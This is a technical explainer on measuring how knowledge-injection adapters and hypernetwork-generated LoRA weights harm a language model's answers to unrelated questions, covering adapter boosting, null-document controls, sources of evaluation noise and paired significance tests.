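# Measuring Collateral Damage from Knowledge-Injection Adapters: Unrelated Facts, Reasoning and Reading Comprehension

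## How documents are written into adapters, and what counts as damage

A knowledge-injection adapter is a small set of extra weights that lets a language model answer questions about a document, such as an amended regulation, a new price list or a research paper, without having that document in its prompt. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "knowledge injection" broadly, for teaching a pretrained model a body of knowledge from a text corpus, whether or not the model already knew some of it. A model works closed-book when it answers from its weights alone and open-book when it has the source text in its prompt. Working open-book requires storing and re-reading the text for every question.

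An adapter that stores a document in its weights alters the model's computation on every prompt while it is attached. A model with an adapter trained on a price list could therefore get worse at naming the largest planet or solving a word problem. Such a loss is called collateral damage, and whether it occurs, and how much, depends partly on how the adapter was made and the scale at which it is applied.

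### The low-rank update

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several large matrices of weights. A matrix W takes in a vector x, the model's internal representation of the text at that point, and returns Wx. Nearly all the adapters discussed here are low-rank updates, or LoRA, which leave W untouched and add a much thinner product beside it:

W' = W + β(α/r)BA

W has d_out rows and d_in columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, so BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is small, usually 8 or 16. The scale α is a constant fixed before training. The boost factor β is 1 for a plain adapter and larger when someone amplifies the adapter after making it. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a model with 4 billion weights. In that system, a rank-16 adapter on three matrices in each of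 36 layers has 21.2 million weights, about half a percent of the model's total.

With the adapter attached, the layer computes Wx + β(α/r)B(Ax), whatever the question is about. A reduces the hidden state x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a shift in the layer's output. As *From LoRA to Language* (2026) observes, an adapter can affect the output only through this product of its weight change and the hidden state. Cancellations aside, the shift is exactly zero only when x is at right angles to every row of A, which is very unlikely for a vector with thousands of entries, but the shift can easily be small. An ideal adapter would have rows in A that respond strongly to text about the document and barely at all to other text. The formula permits this but does not guarantee it, so one has to measure the size of the shift on unrelated text.

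### Training an adapter for each document, or generating it

The older method is to train a fresh A and B on each document by gradient descent. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on 15 recent machine-learning papers and had a language model grade the answers to 450 questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained on the raw text averaged 3.2, those trained on generated question-and-answer pairs averaged 5.9, and those trained on a mixture of these pairs, the original text, summaries and rewrites averaged 6.8. They also found that at a fixed rank, recall falls as the number of facts grows, and that a higher rank delays the decline.

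Training an adapter for each document is slow and can fail. Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, trained on each short document for 200 steps, which took about a minute. On Mistral-7B, 5 of 20 adapters overfitted so badly that the model produced strings like "the the the". Three runs of the same recipe with different random seeds scored 85.5%, 60.9% and 68.1%.

The newer method moves the heavy computation up front by training a hypernetwork, a second network that turns a document into adapter weights in one pass. The best-known example is *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), and most of the evidence on collateral damage concerns it. First, the frozen language model reads the document. The hypernetwork, which has 309 million weights, then takes the activations at each layer and produces a rank-8 adapter for that layer's down-projection, the last matrix in its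 feed-forward block (the MLP). It processes documents over 8,000 tokens in chunks, and each chunk adds another rank-8 block.

Its training is a form of imitation called context distillation. The teacher is the language model with document c in its prompt. The student is the same model with no document but with the generated adapter H(c) attached. For a question x and an answer y, training minimises

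KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p_H(c)(y | x) )

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next word stray from the teacher's. Charakorn and colleagues repeated this over some 3.2 million passages. The finished hypernetwork writes a document into an adapter in under a second, while distilling a single document directly took from 40 seconds to well over 100. Answering closed-book on SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset, the adapted Gemma-2-2B reached 82.5% of the score that the unadapted model gets open-book.

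Every training question in that recipe was about the document, so training never penalized the hypernetwork for disturbing answers to unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that it learned to generate adapters as if the next question would always be about the text it had just read.

The other hypernetwork that recurs in this literature is *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It reads the document through learned memory tokens, passes information between deep and shallow layers while it generates the weights, and adapts the attention matrices as well as the feed-forward ones. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach well beyond small models, generating document adapters for a model with 284 billion weights.

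Trained and generated adapters have quite different weights. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) made both kinds for the same SQuAD passages. They compared the adapters' overall size (the Frobenius norm, or the square root of the sum of squared entries) and how similar in direction the adapters for different passages were (the cosine, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction).

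| Model and method | Size of update | Mean cosine between passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 |
| Gemma-2-2B, trained on raw text | 5.6 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B, trained on questions and answers | 3.5 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on raw text | 8.5 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on questions and answers | 6.1 | 0.025 |

The cosine of 0.888 in the SHINE row means that most of the adapter is the same whichever passage went in, so that common part cannot be knowledge of the particular passage. Devine and colleagues deliberately include such a part as a separate block in every adapter. If the common part is also what harms answers to unrelated questions, a text about bonsai would do roughly as much harm as a text about France. This is one reason to test with a null document, a text with no bearing on the questions. It is only an inference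 from the weights, though, and a large change in weights need not mean a large change in answers. Yang and colleagues were studying how to merge adapters and did not ask unrelated questions.

### The capital of France is now Lyon

β could stay at 1 for everything described so far. People raise it because plain adapters often fail when a document contradicts something the model has already learned. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a document states that the capital of France has moved to Lyon. Doc-to-LoRA generates an adapter with most of its mass in a few middle layers, but the model still answers "Paris".

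Their explanation is a contest of scores. Before it produces a word, a model gives every candidate a score, or logit, and with greedy decoding the highest score is the output. Let the prior margin be the amount by which the base model (the model with no adapter) prefers the old answer:

Δ_prior = score(Paris) − score(Lyon)

Let the adapter margin be the push that the adapter gives in the other direction:

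Δ_LoRA = change in score(Lyon) − change in score(Paris)

The document's answer beats the old one only if Δ_LoRA > Δ_prior, the override condition. In an invented example, the base model scores the old answer, Paris, at 20 and the document's answer, Lyon, at 12, so Δ_prior is 8. The adapter adds 4 to Lyon and takes 1 from Paris, so Δ_LoRA is 5 and Paris still leads, 19 to 16. If the adapter is multiplied by 1.75 and its effect on the scores grows in proportion, Lyon gains 7 and Paris loses 1.75, which puts Lyon ahead, 19 to 18.25. In a real network the proportionality is only approximate, since later layers process the shift non-linearly.

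Cheng and colleagues measured both margins on 194 conflict questions and found that the condition matched the outcome on every one. They call this the strongest validation of their theory, which overstates the result. Given how the margins are defined, the condition just means that Lyon scores higher than Paris with the adapter on, so a mismatch could occur only if some third answer scored highest.

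The better evidence is that adapters fail more often when the base model's prior belief is stronger. When the same questions were sorted by how probable the base model found the true answer, the plain adapter succeeded on 68% of the quarter with the weakest priors and 16% of the quarter with the strongest. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with SHINE, using 3,268 conflicts in which the base model, the adapter and the prompt each had a different answer. The base model had given the first token of its own answer an average probability of 0.962 in cases where that answer survived, and 0.885 in cases where the model gave the adapter's answer instead. In a separate test, Zhong and colleagues retrained Doc-to-LoRA on another model and found that it followed a contradicting document 37.9% of the time and the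 prior belief 55.4% of the time.

It makes sense that the hypernetwork undershoots, because its training rewards reproducing documents in general and doesn't treat facts the model has learned strongly any differently. Nothing in that training would lead it to produce a stronger update for Paris than for the founding date of an obscure company.

### Three ways to turn an adapter up

Uniform boosting multiplies the adapter by β in every layer.

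Selective boosting multiplies the adapter's update, BA, only in the layers where it is already largest. Cheng and colleagues rank the layers by the product of the norms of A and B, take the top 25%, and set the multiplier β to 1.75. They scale A alone, which has the same effect as scaling BA. The choice of layers affected accuracy on 30 conflict questions. Boosting the top quarter gave 43%, a random quarter about 31%, and the bottom quarter 23%, the same as no boost.

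Conflict-aware boosting first has the base model answer the question without the adapter. If the answer contains a phrase such as "not sure" or "I don't know", the method applies the plain adapter. If the answer sounds confident, the method applies the adapter with a stronger selective boost (the top 33% of layers at β = 2.0).

Conflict-aware boosting checks only whether the base model is confident and never compares its answer with the document. Small models are confident about almost everything. In a version that used the model's own probabilities instead of key phrases, with the threshold at 0.3, the boost switched on for 193 of 194 conflict questions, but also for 98 of 100 questions about invented entities, which the model could not have learned about. An unrelated question such as "Which is the largest planet?" would also draw a confident answer and so receive the full boost. For unrelated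 questions, conflict-aware boosting is therefore nearly the same as a stronger selective boost with a confidence check added.

To measure the benefit, Cheng and colleagues wrote KID-Bench, a set of 489 closed-book questions with a short document behind each. Of these, 245 ask about fictional people, companies and treaties. Another 50 are meant to combine a new fact with an old one. The remaining 194 are conflicts in three grades: light (the host of a future Olympics), medium (the speed of light) and deep (the formula of water, the capital of France). An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected string, which for conflicts is the document's false claim. These are the results on Gemma-2B, in percent:

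| Adapter | Novel (245) | Combination (50) | Light (64) | Medium (61) | Deep (69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.7 | 68.0 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 46.4 |
| Selective boosting | 95.5 | 68.0 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 60.9 |
| Conflict-aware boosting | 97.1 | 64.0 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 71.0 |

Out of 69 questions on deeply held facts, the plain adapter answers 32 correctly, selective boosting 42 and conflict-aware boosting 49. The 95% interval is 35.1% to 58.0% for the plain adapter and 59.4% to 80.4% for conflict-aware boosting, so the larger gain is hard to attribute to chance. However, the questions paraphrase only 24 facts, so they carry less information than 69 independent questions would. Much of the difference between the two kinds of boosting seems to come from the amount of boosting. Selective boosting at β = 2.0, still applied to a quarter of the layers, reaches 68.1%, two questions short of the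 conflict-aware result.

Mistral-7B shows a similar gain, from 53.6% to 69.6% and 72.5%. Qwen-4B needed β = 3.0 because its adapters were initially only about a quarter as large. The effect of a boost factor therefore depends on the size of the adapter it multiplies. Different conventions for α make comparison harder still. Charakorn and colleagues let training set a separate scale for each layer, and Devine and colleagues do not divide by the rank.

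On 500 questions from CounterFact, an existing set of false facts, conflict-aware boosting only raised the success rate from the plain adapter's 92.8% to 96.6%. Keeping the document in the prompt works better where that is possible. Given the document and an explicit instruction to trust it, Gemma-2B answered 99.2% of the medium and deep conflicts correctly, against 76.9% with conflict-aware boosting. Boosting is for cases where the document has to be stored in the weights, but β also multiplies the shift on unrelated prompts.

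### What counts as collateral damage

An unrelated question is one whose correct answer does not depend on the injected document. Collateral damage is a loss of accuracy on unrelated questions caused by attaching or boosting the adapter. Zhong and colleagues use the same phrase for a similar measurement, in which they ask a model with an adapter made from an unrelated passage general-knowledge questions.

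When the model adapted on the Lyon document is asked for the capital of France, neither "Paris" nor "Lyon" counts as damage. "Paris" means the model failed to learn the document, and that failure belongs in the KID-Bench table above. "Lyon" is false, but it is the answer that the person who injected the document asked for.

A model that has fully learned that the French capital moved to Lyon should now name the Rhône or the Saône when asked which river flows through the capital. Researchers who edit facts in language models call such knock-on changes ripple effects. If the test still lists the Seine as the right answer, the model's new answer would be marked wrong, so evaluators have to remove questions like this or change their answer keys.

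A question about the capital of Germany is unrelated by the definition, because the answer is Berlin whatever has happened in France. Answering "Lyon" would therefore be collateral damage. This question is a harder test than asking who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, because its wording is so close to what the adapter has to respond to. A test set of only remote questions could miss this kind of damage.

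Some published questions are hard to classify as related or unrelated to the supplied document. One KID-Bench combination item supplies a document about a Finnish energy company and asks "What currency does Finland use?" The item is meant to test whether the model can use new and old knowledge together, but the base model could answer it without the document, so strictly speaking the question is unrelated. The fall from 68.0% to 64.0% in the combination column, two questions out of 50, may therefore include some collateral damage as well as some failure to combine facts. The published totals are not detailed enough to separate the two.

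Researchers have looked for damage with four families of tests:

- Factual recall tests put short closed-book questions on subjects that the document does not touch, such as the tallest mountain or the author of a famous play.
- Multiple-choice reasoning tests, modelled on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, compare the scores that the model gives to the options A to D, so they can register a shift in preference even when the model would have written a sensible sentence.
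- Mathematics tests, mostly school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K, require several correct steps in a row, and a small disturbance at any step can spoil the final number.
- Extractive question answering tests, usually on SQuAD, ask for a phrase from a passage, and they measure collateral damage only when that passage is in the prompt and the adapter holds some other document; with the passage itself in the adapter, the same dataset measures learning.

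## What to compare the adapted model with: the base model, null documents and other controls

Suppose a base model answers 80% of a set of unrelated questions correctly, but only 71% after someone injects a document and boosts the adapter. These two scores don't show why accuracy fell by nine points. The document may have affected answers on neighbouring subjects, or an adapter made from any other document might have lowered the score just as much. The boost may have done most of the harm. The evaluation code may also have treated the two models differently, producing the drop without any damage to the model.

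The remedy for collateral damage depends on its cause. If the document's content leaks into answers about nearby subjects, the user can switch the adapter off for those subjects. If every adapter does harm, the training recipe or the hypernetwork has to change. If the boost causes the harm, β should be lowered. Distinguishing these cases requires controls, which are versions of the model that share most features of the adapted one but lack the document.

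### An adapter can change the score without its document

A comparison with the base model can mislead in either direction. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a separate adapter for each passage that held part of an answer. As a control, they trained one general adapter on 400 examples sampled from the same training data, enough to teach the model how to answer such questions but not the details of every passage. On 300 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires joining facts from several passages, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 14.0% correctly with no adapter, 18.3% with adapters made from the right passages and 24.7% with the general adapter. In that case, practice with the format is enough to account for the passage adapters' whole gain over the base model. It isn't always enough. On HotpotQA, a similar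 test, the general adapter left Qwen2.5-7B at 20.3%, while the passage adapters raised it to 32.3%.

Such a gain can hide a loss. If an adapter teaches the model to answer five more questions in the expected form but makes it forget the answers to five others, the score stays the same.

Training an adapter can also lower scores when the training data doesn't include the document. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for 150 Wikipedia articles on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had the model fill in blanks in sentences about each article without the text in the prompt. Compared with the model before training, adapters trained on the article's text raised recall by 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adapters trained only on questions and answers about the article lowered it by 0.132 (95% interval 0.087 to 0.176). This drop isn't collateral damage in the strict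 sense, because the blanks concern the adapter's own article, but the article's text cannot have caused it.

### What each control isolates

The easiest control to run is the same adapter with β set to zero. Each adapted layer then computes only Wx, so every answer should match the base model's exactly. Any difference means there is a fault in the pipeline. Pulici and colleagues describe four such faults in their own work, none of which stopped a run. In one, part of the evaluation code still applied a repetition penalty (a setting that discourages the model from reusing words). They first attributed the resulting spread in scores to randomness in the compressed model, but once every run used the same settings, all 150 scores repeated exactly. In another, they had trained adapters on a base model with 4-bit weights and evaluated them on a 16-bit copy. Correcting this lowered the gain in recall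 by 0.045, to 0.094.

A run at β = 0 would expose both kinds of fault, provided that it uses the adapted model's code and precision. It cannot expose a mistake in training or scaling the adapter, because multiplying by zero also removes the mistake's effect.

A control with random weights tests whether the size of the update alone does the harm. The evaluator fills A and B with random numbers, at the same rank and in the same layers, and rescales the result to the real adapter's norm. If the model loses as many correct answers with the random update as with the real one, size is enough to explain the harm. If it loses fewer, the result is harder to interpret, because the two updates also differ in how their size is distributed across directions. Yang and colleagues found that hypernetwork-generated adapters are "spectrally concentrated", which means that most of an update's size lies in a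 few directions. A rank-8 update stretches eight input directions by factors σ₁ to σ₈, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. With a norm of 1, an update concentrated in one direction has σ₁ = 1, while one spread evenly over eight has σ = 1/√8, or about 0.35, in each. The concentrated update therefore changes a hidden state that lies along its main direction almost three times as much, at the same norm.

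Trained adapters, unlike random numbers, also tend towards directions that real text occupies. In *Mostly Reading*, updates trained on different articles were nearly perpendicular, but their mean cosine of 0.0066 was almost four times what independent random starting points would produce. Pulici and colleagues take this as a sign that the A matrices had moved towards shared input directions.

In an experiment outside knowledge injection, random weights and an adapter trained on something unrelated gave different results as controls. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, attached a frozen adapter carrying an unwanted trait, such as flattery, while training a second adapter, so that the second would be under less pressure to learn the trait. They then tried two controls in place of the frozen adapter. Random weights with the same norm had about the same effect as attaching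 nothing in all nine setups. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait, such as writing in capitals, weakened both the unwanted trait and the wanted one on average, an effect that testing only random weights would have missed.

An adapter made from a null document is the closest control for the real adapter. The two have the same size, shape and format, and share any tendencies the hypernetwork gives every adapter, so they differ only in content. Like a null document, the document under study (the target document) leaves the right answers to unrelated questions unchanged, but it may share their subject and wording, as the Lyon document does with a question about Germany's capital. A null document must also be on a subject far from that of the test questions.

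*Mostly Reading* has the best measurement of how an unrelated trained adapter affects closed-book recall. Across 26 collections of articles, Pulici and colleagues replaced each article's own adapter with random ones from outside the collection. The articles' own adapters raised recall by 0.105 over the base model's 0.45 or so, and the random ones recovered 2% of that gain, with an interval from −19% to 17%. The random adapters therefore probably changed recall by no more than about 0.02 in either direction, though it had plenty of room to fall. They greatly improved reading when the text was in the prompt, so they were not inert. This is decent evidence that the mere presence of an adapter had little effect on recall in this setting, though it comes from one model and one training recipe, with no boosting.

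Tang and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing all the retrieved passages with random ones before making the adapters. Average accuracy over four datasets never fell below the base model's, and they infer that a model can detect and disregard irrelevant knowledge in its weights. The result doesn't establish this, because a gain from the answer format could have offset a loss of knowledge. Including their general adapter in this experiment would have helped to separate the two effects, but they left it out.

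For adapters trained on a text and question-and-answer pairs, another useful control is to train on the same pairs without the text, which isolates the effect of practice at answering. Pulici and colleagues also swapped the texts, training on one article's questions with another article's prose. Recall rose by 0.056 on the article that supplied the prose. On the article that supplied the questions, recall changed by −0.028, with an interval that just includes zero. The control without the text does not apply to a hypernetwork that takes only the document as input, because there are no questions to keep.

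### A base score near zero hides damage

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) used both a wrong-document control and a random-weight control in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*. For each of 150 films, they trained a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3.5-2B on a short list of facts, such as the director and release year, and asked held-out questions with no supporting text in the prompt. The scores below are exact-match scores averaged over 30 films, and those in the random-weight row are also averaged over five seeds.

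| Adapter attached | Score | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | – |
| Random weights | 0.000 | −0.017 |
| Another film's adapter | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| The film's own adapter | 0.300 | +0.283 |

This is convincing evidence of learning. Only the right adapter helps (the interval around the gain is 0.183 to 0.400), so the improvement cannot come from a general change in how the model answers.

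This table provides almost no evidence about damage, because the base model scored only 0.017 and no adapter could lower the score by more than that. Even an adapter that reduced the model to gibberish would show a loss of only 1.7 points. The random adapter did score zero, but we can't tell from the table whether it wrecked the model or barely changed it. The published p-value for that fall is below 0.001, but its interval reaches zero, and the whole fall comes from the one film that the base model knew something about. Pulici and colleagues warn against reading the wrong adapter's score of 0.000 as proof that it is equivalent to no adapter. They describe the random adapter as having the same rank and positions as the trained ones, but do not mention rescaling it to the same norm.

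A test for damage therefore needs questions that the base model mostly gets right. Extremely easy questions are not ideal, though, because the base model may score the right answer so far above the others that a moderately harmful adapter changes none of its answers.

### How to match a null document

The aim is for the null adapter to differ from the target adapter in content and in nothing else.

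1. Pick documents of the same length and from the same kind of source. Length can change the adapter's rank. In the system that Devine and colleagues built, a document of k chunks gets an adapter of rank 16(k + 1), so one chunk gives rank 32 and eight chunks give rank 144. A full page on bonsai is a poor match for a single sentence about Lyon.

2. Match the number of facts and the way the document presents them. When Cheng and colleagues joined three conflict documents into one, conflict-aware boosting got 8 of 18 facts across, against 71% for single documents, so facts appear to compete for space. If the target document contradicts what the model knows, some of the null documents should contradict it too, on a remote subject. Otherwise the comparison mixes up the subject with the contradiction.

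3. Make every adapter with the same hypernetwork, or with the same training steps, learning rate and number of question-and-answer pairs. Then check that the settings had the same effect on each document. In *Mostly Reading*, a default limit of 1,024 tokens cut the end off long training examples, and for 44% of documents no example kept any part of its answer. A limit like that could cripple the adapter for a long target document and leave those for short null documents intact.

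4. Test whether each adapter has learned its own document. Tang and colleagues examined an earlier hypernetwork, DyP-RAG, whose adapters were almost identical whatever passage went in. With it, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 6.0% of questions about recent news, against 7.2% with no adapter. A comparison of target and null adapters from such a system would show no effect of content, simply because neither adapter holds any.

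5. Apply the same boosting rule and the same β. Selective boosting ranks the layers separately for each adapter, so record which layers it picks. On Gemma-2B the choice is fairly stable, with the same six layers ranking in the top quarter for over 80% of the 20 documents that Cheng and colleagues examined. Conflict-aware boosting looks only at the base model's answer, so it boosts target and null adapters on the same questions. Make sure that β multiplies the update once: scaling both A and B by 1.75 multiplies the product by 3.06.

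6. Compare the norms after boosting, layer by layer. Suppose the target adapter has a norm of 30 and the null adapter 24. Under uniform boosting at 1.75 these become 52.5 and 42. The comparison at equal β shows what this document does under this procedure, including any effect of its larger adapter. Multiplying the null adapter by a further 1.25 brings the norms level, and a second comparison then shows how much of the difference was due to size. Adapters trained by one recipe may need no adjustment, as in the film study, where all had nearly identical magnitudes.

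7. Check for overlap with the test questions. Matching words is a start, but it misses paraphrases. One rule that Cheng and colleagues tried looks for a shared word of at least four letters, and it misses the link between "What did WHO ban?" and a document about a World Health Organization ban on chocolate. The rule caught 17 of 20 reworded questions, and all 20 after they added a list of acronyms and accepted three-letter words. Someone should still read the documents against the questions. Overlap can raise scores as well as lower them, since a passage on Jupiter's moons would help with "Which is the largest planet?"

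8. Use several null documents, chosen before looking at any scores, and report the spread as well as the average. Pulici and colleagues averaged five random adapters for each collection because single ones varied so much, from 0.57 to 1.19 times the score of the articles' own adapters on open-book questions. An evaluator with one null document could have drawn either extreme.

### Two tests that are easy to confuse

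Cheng and colleagues injected a conflict document and asked unrelated questions, and also injected an unrelated document and asked the conflict questions. The two tests measure different things, as the grid shows.

| Document in the adapter | "What is the capital of France?" | "Which is the largest planet?" |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon is the new capital | Has the model learned the document? | Does this adapter cause collateral damage? |
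| Bonsai care | Does "Lyon" appear without the document? Is "Paris" lost? | How much damage does any adapter cause? |

The top right cell is the usual damage test. Cheng and colleagues ran it with 15 general-knowledge questions, of which the base model answered 14 correctly and the model with conflict-aware boosting answered an average of 13.7. They reported no results for a neutral document on those questions, so the bottom right cell is empty, and we can't tell how much of the small drop came from the content and how much from the adapter.

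In the bottom left cell, they injected passages on subjects such as bonsai and sourdough bread and asked 30 conflict questions. The adapted model gave the fabricated answer, which appears only in the conflict document they left out, on 1 question. It gave the original fact on 21, compared with 24 for the base model.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that content drives the override and that generating an adapter does not by itself create false answers. Thirty questions are enough to support this conclusion. One fabricated answer in 30 gives a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 17%, and even 17% is far below the 46% to 71% at which the right documents override deeply held facts. The adapter may not have caused the one fabricated answer, since there is no count of how often the base model gives such answers without an adapter.

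The other figure matters more for collateral damage. A question about the capital of France is unrelated to a bonsai adapter, so "Paris" is still the right answer with the adapter attached. The fall from 24 to 21 correct answers out of 30 is therefore a ten-point loss on unrelated questions. It could easily be chance. If exactly three answers changed, all from right to wrong, and each change was equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four. But 30 questions are also too few to rule out a real ten-point loss, which would be serious. Cheng and colleagues do not state whether they boosted these null adapters, so it is also unclear whether any loss should be attributed to plain adapters or boosted ones.

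### Splitting a nine-point loss

With a matched null document, the evaluator can divide up the nine points in the opening example. The evaluator measures accuracy on the same unrelated questions for the base model, which scores 80%, and for each of the four combinations of document and strength. These figures are invented.

| | Plain adapter | Boosted adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Null document | 79 | 76 |
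| Target document | 78 | 71 |

The loss from 80 to 71 then has four parts:

- Adapter presence: 80 − 79 = 1 point
- Content: 79 − 78 = 1 point
- Boosting in general: 79 − 76 = 3 points
- Boosting of this content: (78 − 71) − (79 − 76) = 4 points

The last part is an interaction, the extra harm from boosting this adapter compared with boosting the null one. The scores that decide between "Paris" and "Lyon" suggest how it could arise. Suppose that on the question about Germany's capital, the base model scores "Berlin" 8 higher than "Lyon", and the unboosted Lyon adapter reduces that gap by 5. The answer is still "Berlin". At β = 1.75 the reduction grows to about 8.75 and the answer becomes "Lyon". A bonsai adapter has no such effect to enlarge, so boosting it does only the general kind of harm.

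The null document shows that four of the nine points lost would have been lost whichever document was in the adapter, one from the adapter's presence and three from boosting. The other five depend on the Lyon document. Without the null document, the evaluator would know only that the score fell two points with the plain adapter and seven more with boosting, and could attribute all nine to the Lyon document. Not using the adapter on questions about capitals might recover the five points, but it would not recover the four lost on questions about planets or plays with any boosted adapter.

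A part can also be negative. If the plain null adapter had scored 82, because adapters from this system improve the format of answers, the adapter's presence would account for a gain of two points and its content for a loss of four. The comparison with the base model would still show a loss of two points, half the loss caused by the content.

The interaction is the hardest part to measure because it combines four scores, each with its own error. A few flipped answers in any one score can change the interaction noticeably.

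## How large a difference counts as noise

The four parts of that invented nine-point loss are one, one, three and four points. On a test of 100 questions, a single answer changes the score by one point, so an evaluator can't conclude much from differences this small without knowing the noise, which is how far the scores would move even if the adapter did no harm. A longer test reduces some kinds of noise but not others.

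### What varies from one test to the next

| What varies | Example | Does a longer test reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A different 1,000 trivia questions, just as suitable | Yes |
| Decoding | A different answer drawn at random from the model's probabilities | Yes |
| Numerical precision | Rounding that depends on the server, the batch or the number format | Partly |
| Prompt wording | With or without the model's chat template | No, if every question uses the same template |
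| Document | Bonsai care or sourdough bread | No |
| Training seed | A different random start for the adapter or hypernetwork | No |

Random luck on individual answers mostly cancels out over a thousand questions, but an unlucky training run affects all of them at once, so its effect doesn't cancel in the same way.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first row data noise and the spread from answering the same question again prediction noise. Their variances add up to the total variance. Repeating a run on the same questions shows only the prediction noise, so it can badly understate the total noise. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and both give the same answers every time. The two-point lead is the same in every run, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

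Cheng and colleagues, like many others in this field, use greedy decoding, which removes the random draw. That is fine if the adapted model will also run that way in use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random the draw is) just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being measured. Miller recommends drawing several answers per question and averaging their scores. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, drawing four answers per question halves the variance of the score, and drawing more can remove at most two thirds of it. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can skip the draw and use the probability that the model gives to the correct option.

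Even greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable. Computers round at every step, and the result depends on the order of the sums, which can change with the hardware or with the other requests in the batch. If two answers are nearly tied, this rounding can determine which one the model gives. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured how often answers changed in two models that pick one option from a list. Out of 2,400 answers, restarting the same server with identical settings changed between 0 and 22, or up to 0.92%. Moving to different serving software changed 6 to 16, and using a different batch size changed 8 to 15. Storing the weights in 8 bits changed 21 to 51 answers, and storing them in 4 bits changed 84 to 139. An evaluator who ran the base model in 16 bits and the adapted one in 4 bits might therefore see 3.5% to 5.8% of answers change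 even if the adapter had no effect.

Rounding has more chances to change a written answer, since one changed word alters everything after it. Pulici and colleagues compared two 16-bit runs of the same base model, with the same code and questions, and found identical text in only 883 of 1,050 cases, though average recall barely differed. Their 4-bit runs agreed on all 1,393 comparable answers. The noise floor therefore depends on the set-up, and the evaluator has to measure it, for instance by running the adapted model's code twice at β = 0 and counting the flips. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of null test, on two samples from one unchanged model.

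Results can also depend on how a question is worded. KID-Bench has two or three phrasings of each question, and Cheng and colleagues found that the plain adapter got 14 of the 72 conflict facts right under one phrasing and wrong under another. When Pulici and colleagues removed the chat template on 35 documents, the measured benefit of the adapters changed by 0.057, with an interval from −0.069 to 0.183, which includes changes larger than the benefit itself.

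The training seed is the easiest source of noise to forget. For adapters trained one document at a time on Mistral-7B, scores differed by up to 25 points across the three seeds. A hypernetwork produces the same adapter from the same document every time, apart from rounding, but the hypernetwork itself was trained with a seed. A hundred adapters from one published hypernetwork therefore all depend on a single training run. They can support a claim about that hypernetwork, but they provide little evidence of how another run of the same recipe would perform.

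Most published error bars cover only the first row or two of the table. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

### The standard error, and why to count flips

Suppose a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of those the evaluator might have asked. The standard error of p is

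SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and p ± 1.96 SE is a 95% interval. A base model that gets 700 of 1,000 unrelated questions right has a standard error of 1.45 points and an interval of about 67% to 73%.

With the adapter attached, 30 questions go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right, so the model's score falls by 1.0 point to 69%. A reader who has only the two percentages must treat the runs as independent and add their variances. This gives a standard error of 2.06 points for the difference and an interval of about ±4.0 points around the loss.

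But the two runs are far from independent. Both models answered the same questions, and on 950 of them the adapter made no difference to the mark. Let L be the number of questions lost (right to wrong) and G the number gained (wrong to right). Scoring each question −1, +1 or 0 gives

change = (G − L) / n

SE = √( [ (L + G)/n − ((L − G)/n)² ] / n )

With L = 30 and G = 20, the bracket is 0.05 − 0.0001 = 0.0499, and the standard error is 0.71 points. The paired 95% interval runs from −2.4 to +0.4, about a third as wide as the unpaired one. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that when losses and gains balance, this variance is the flip rate divided by n. It therefore doesn't depend on the base model's accuracy.

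McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the flips. If the adapter does no net damage, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The statistic is

(L − G)² / (L + G) = 10² / 50 = 2

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16. Adding up the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives 0.20. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact version, on the grounds that only losses matter, and here it gives 0.10. By the usual 0.05 threshold none of the three shows damage.

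Pairing works so well here because an adapter changes only a small share of the answers. It helps less when the two models differ more and each gives one randomly sampled answer per question. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to reach significance without pairing and by 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers per problem lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

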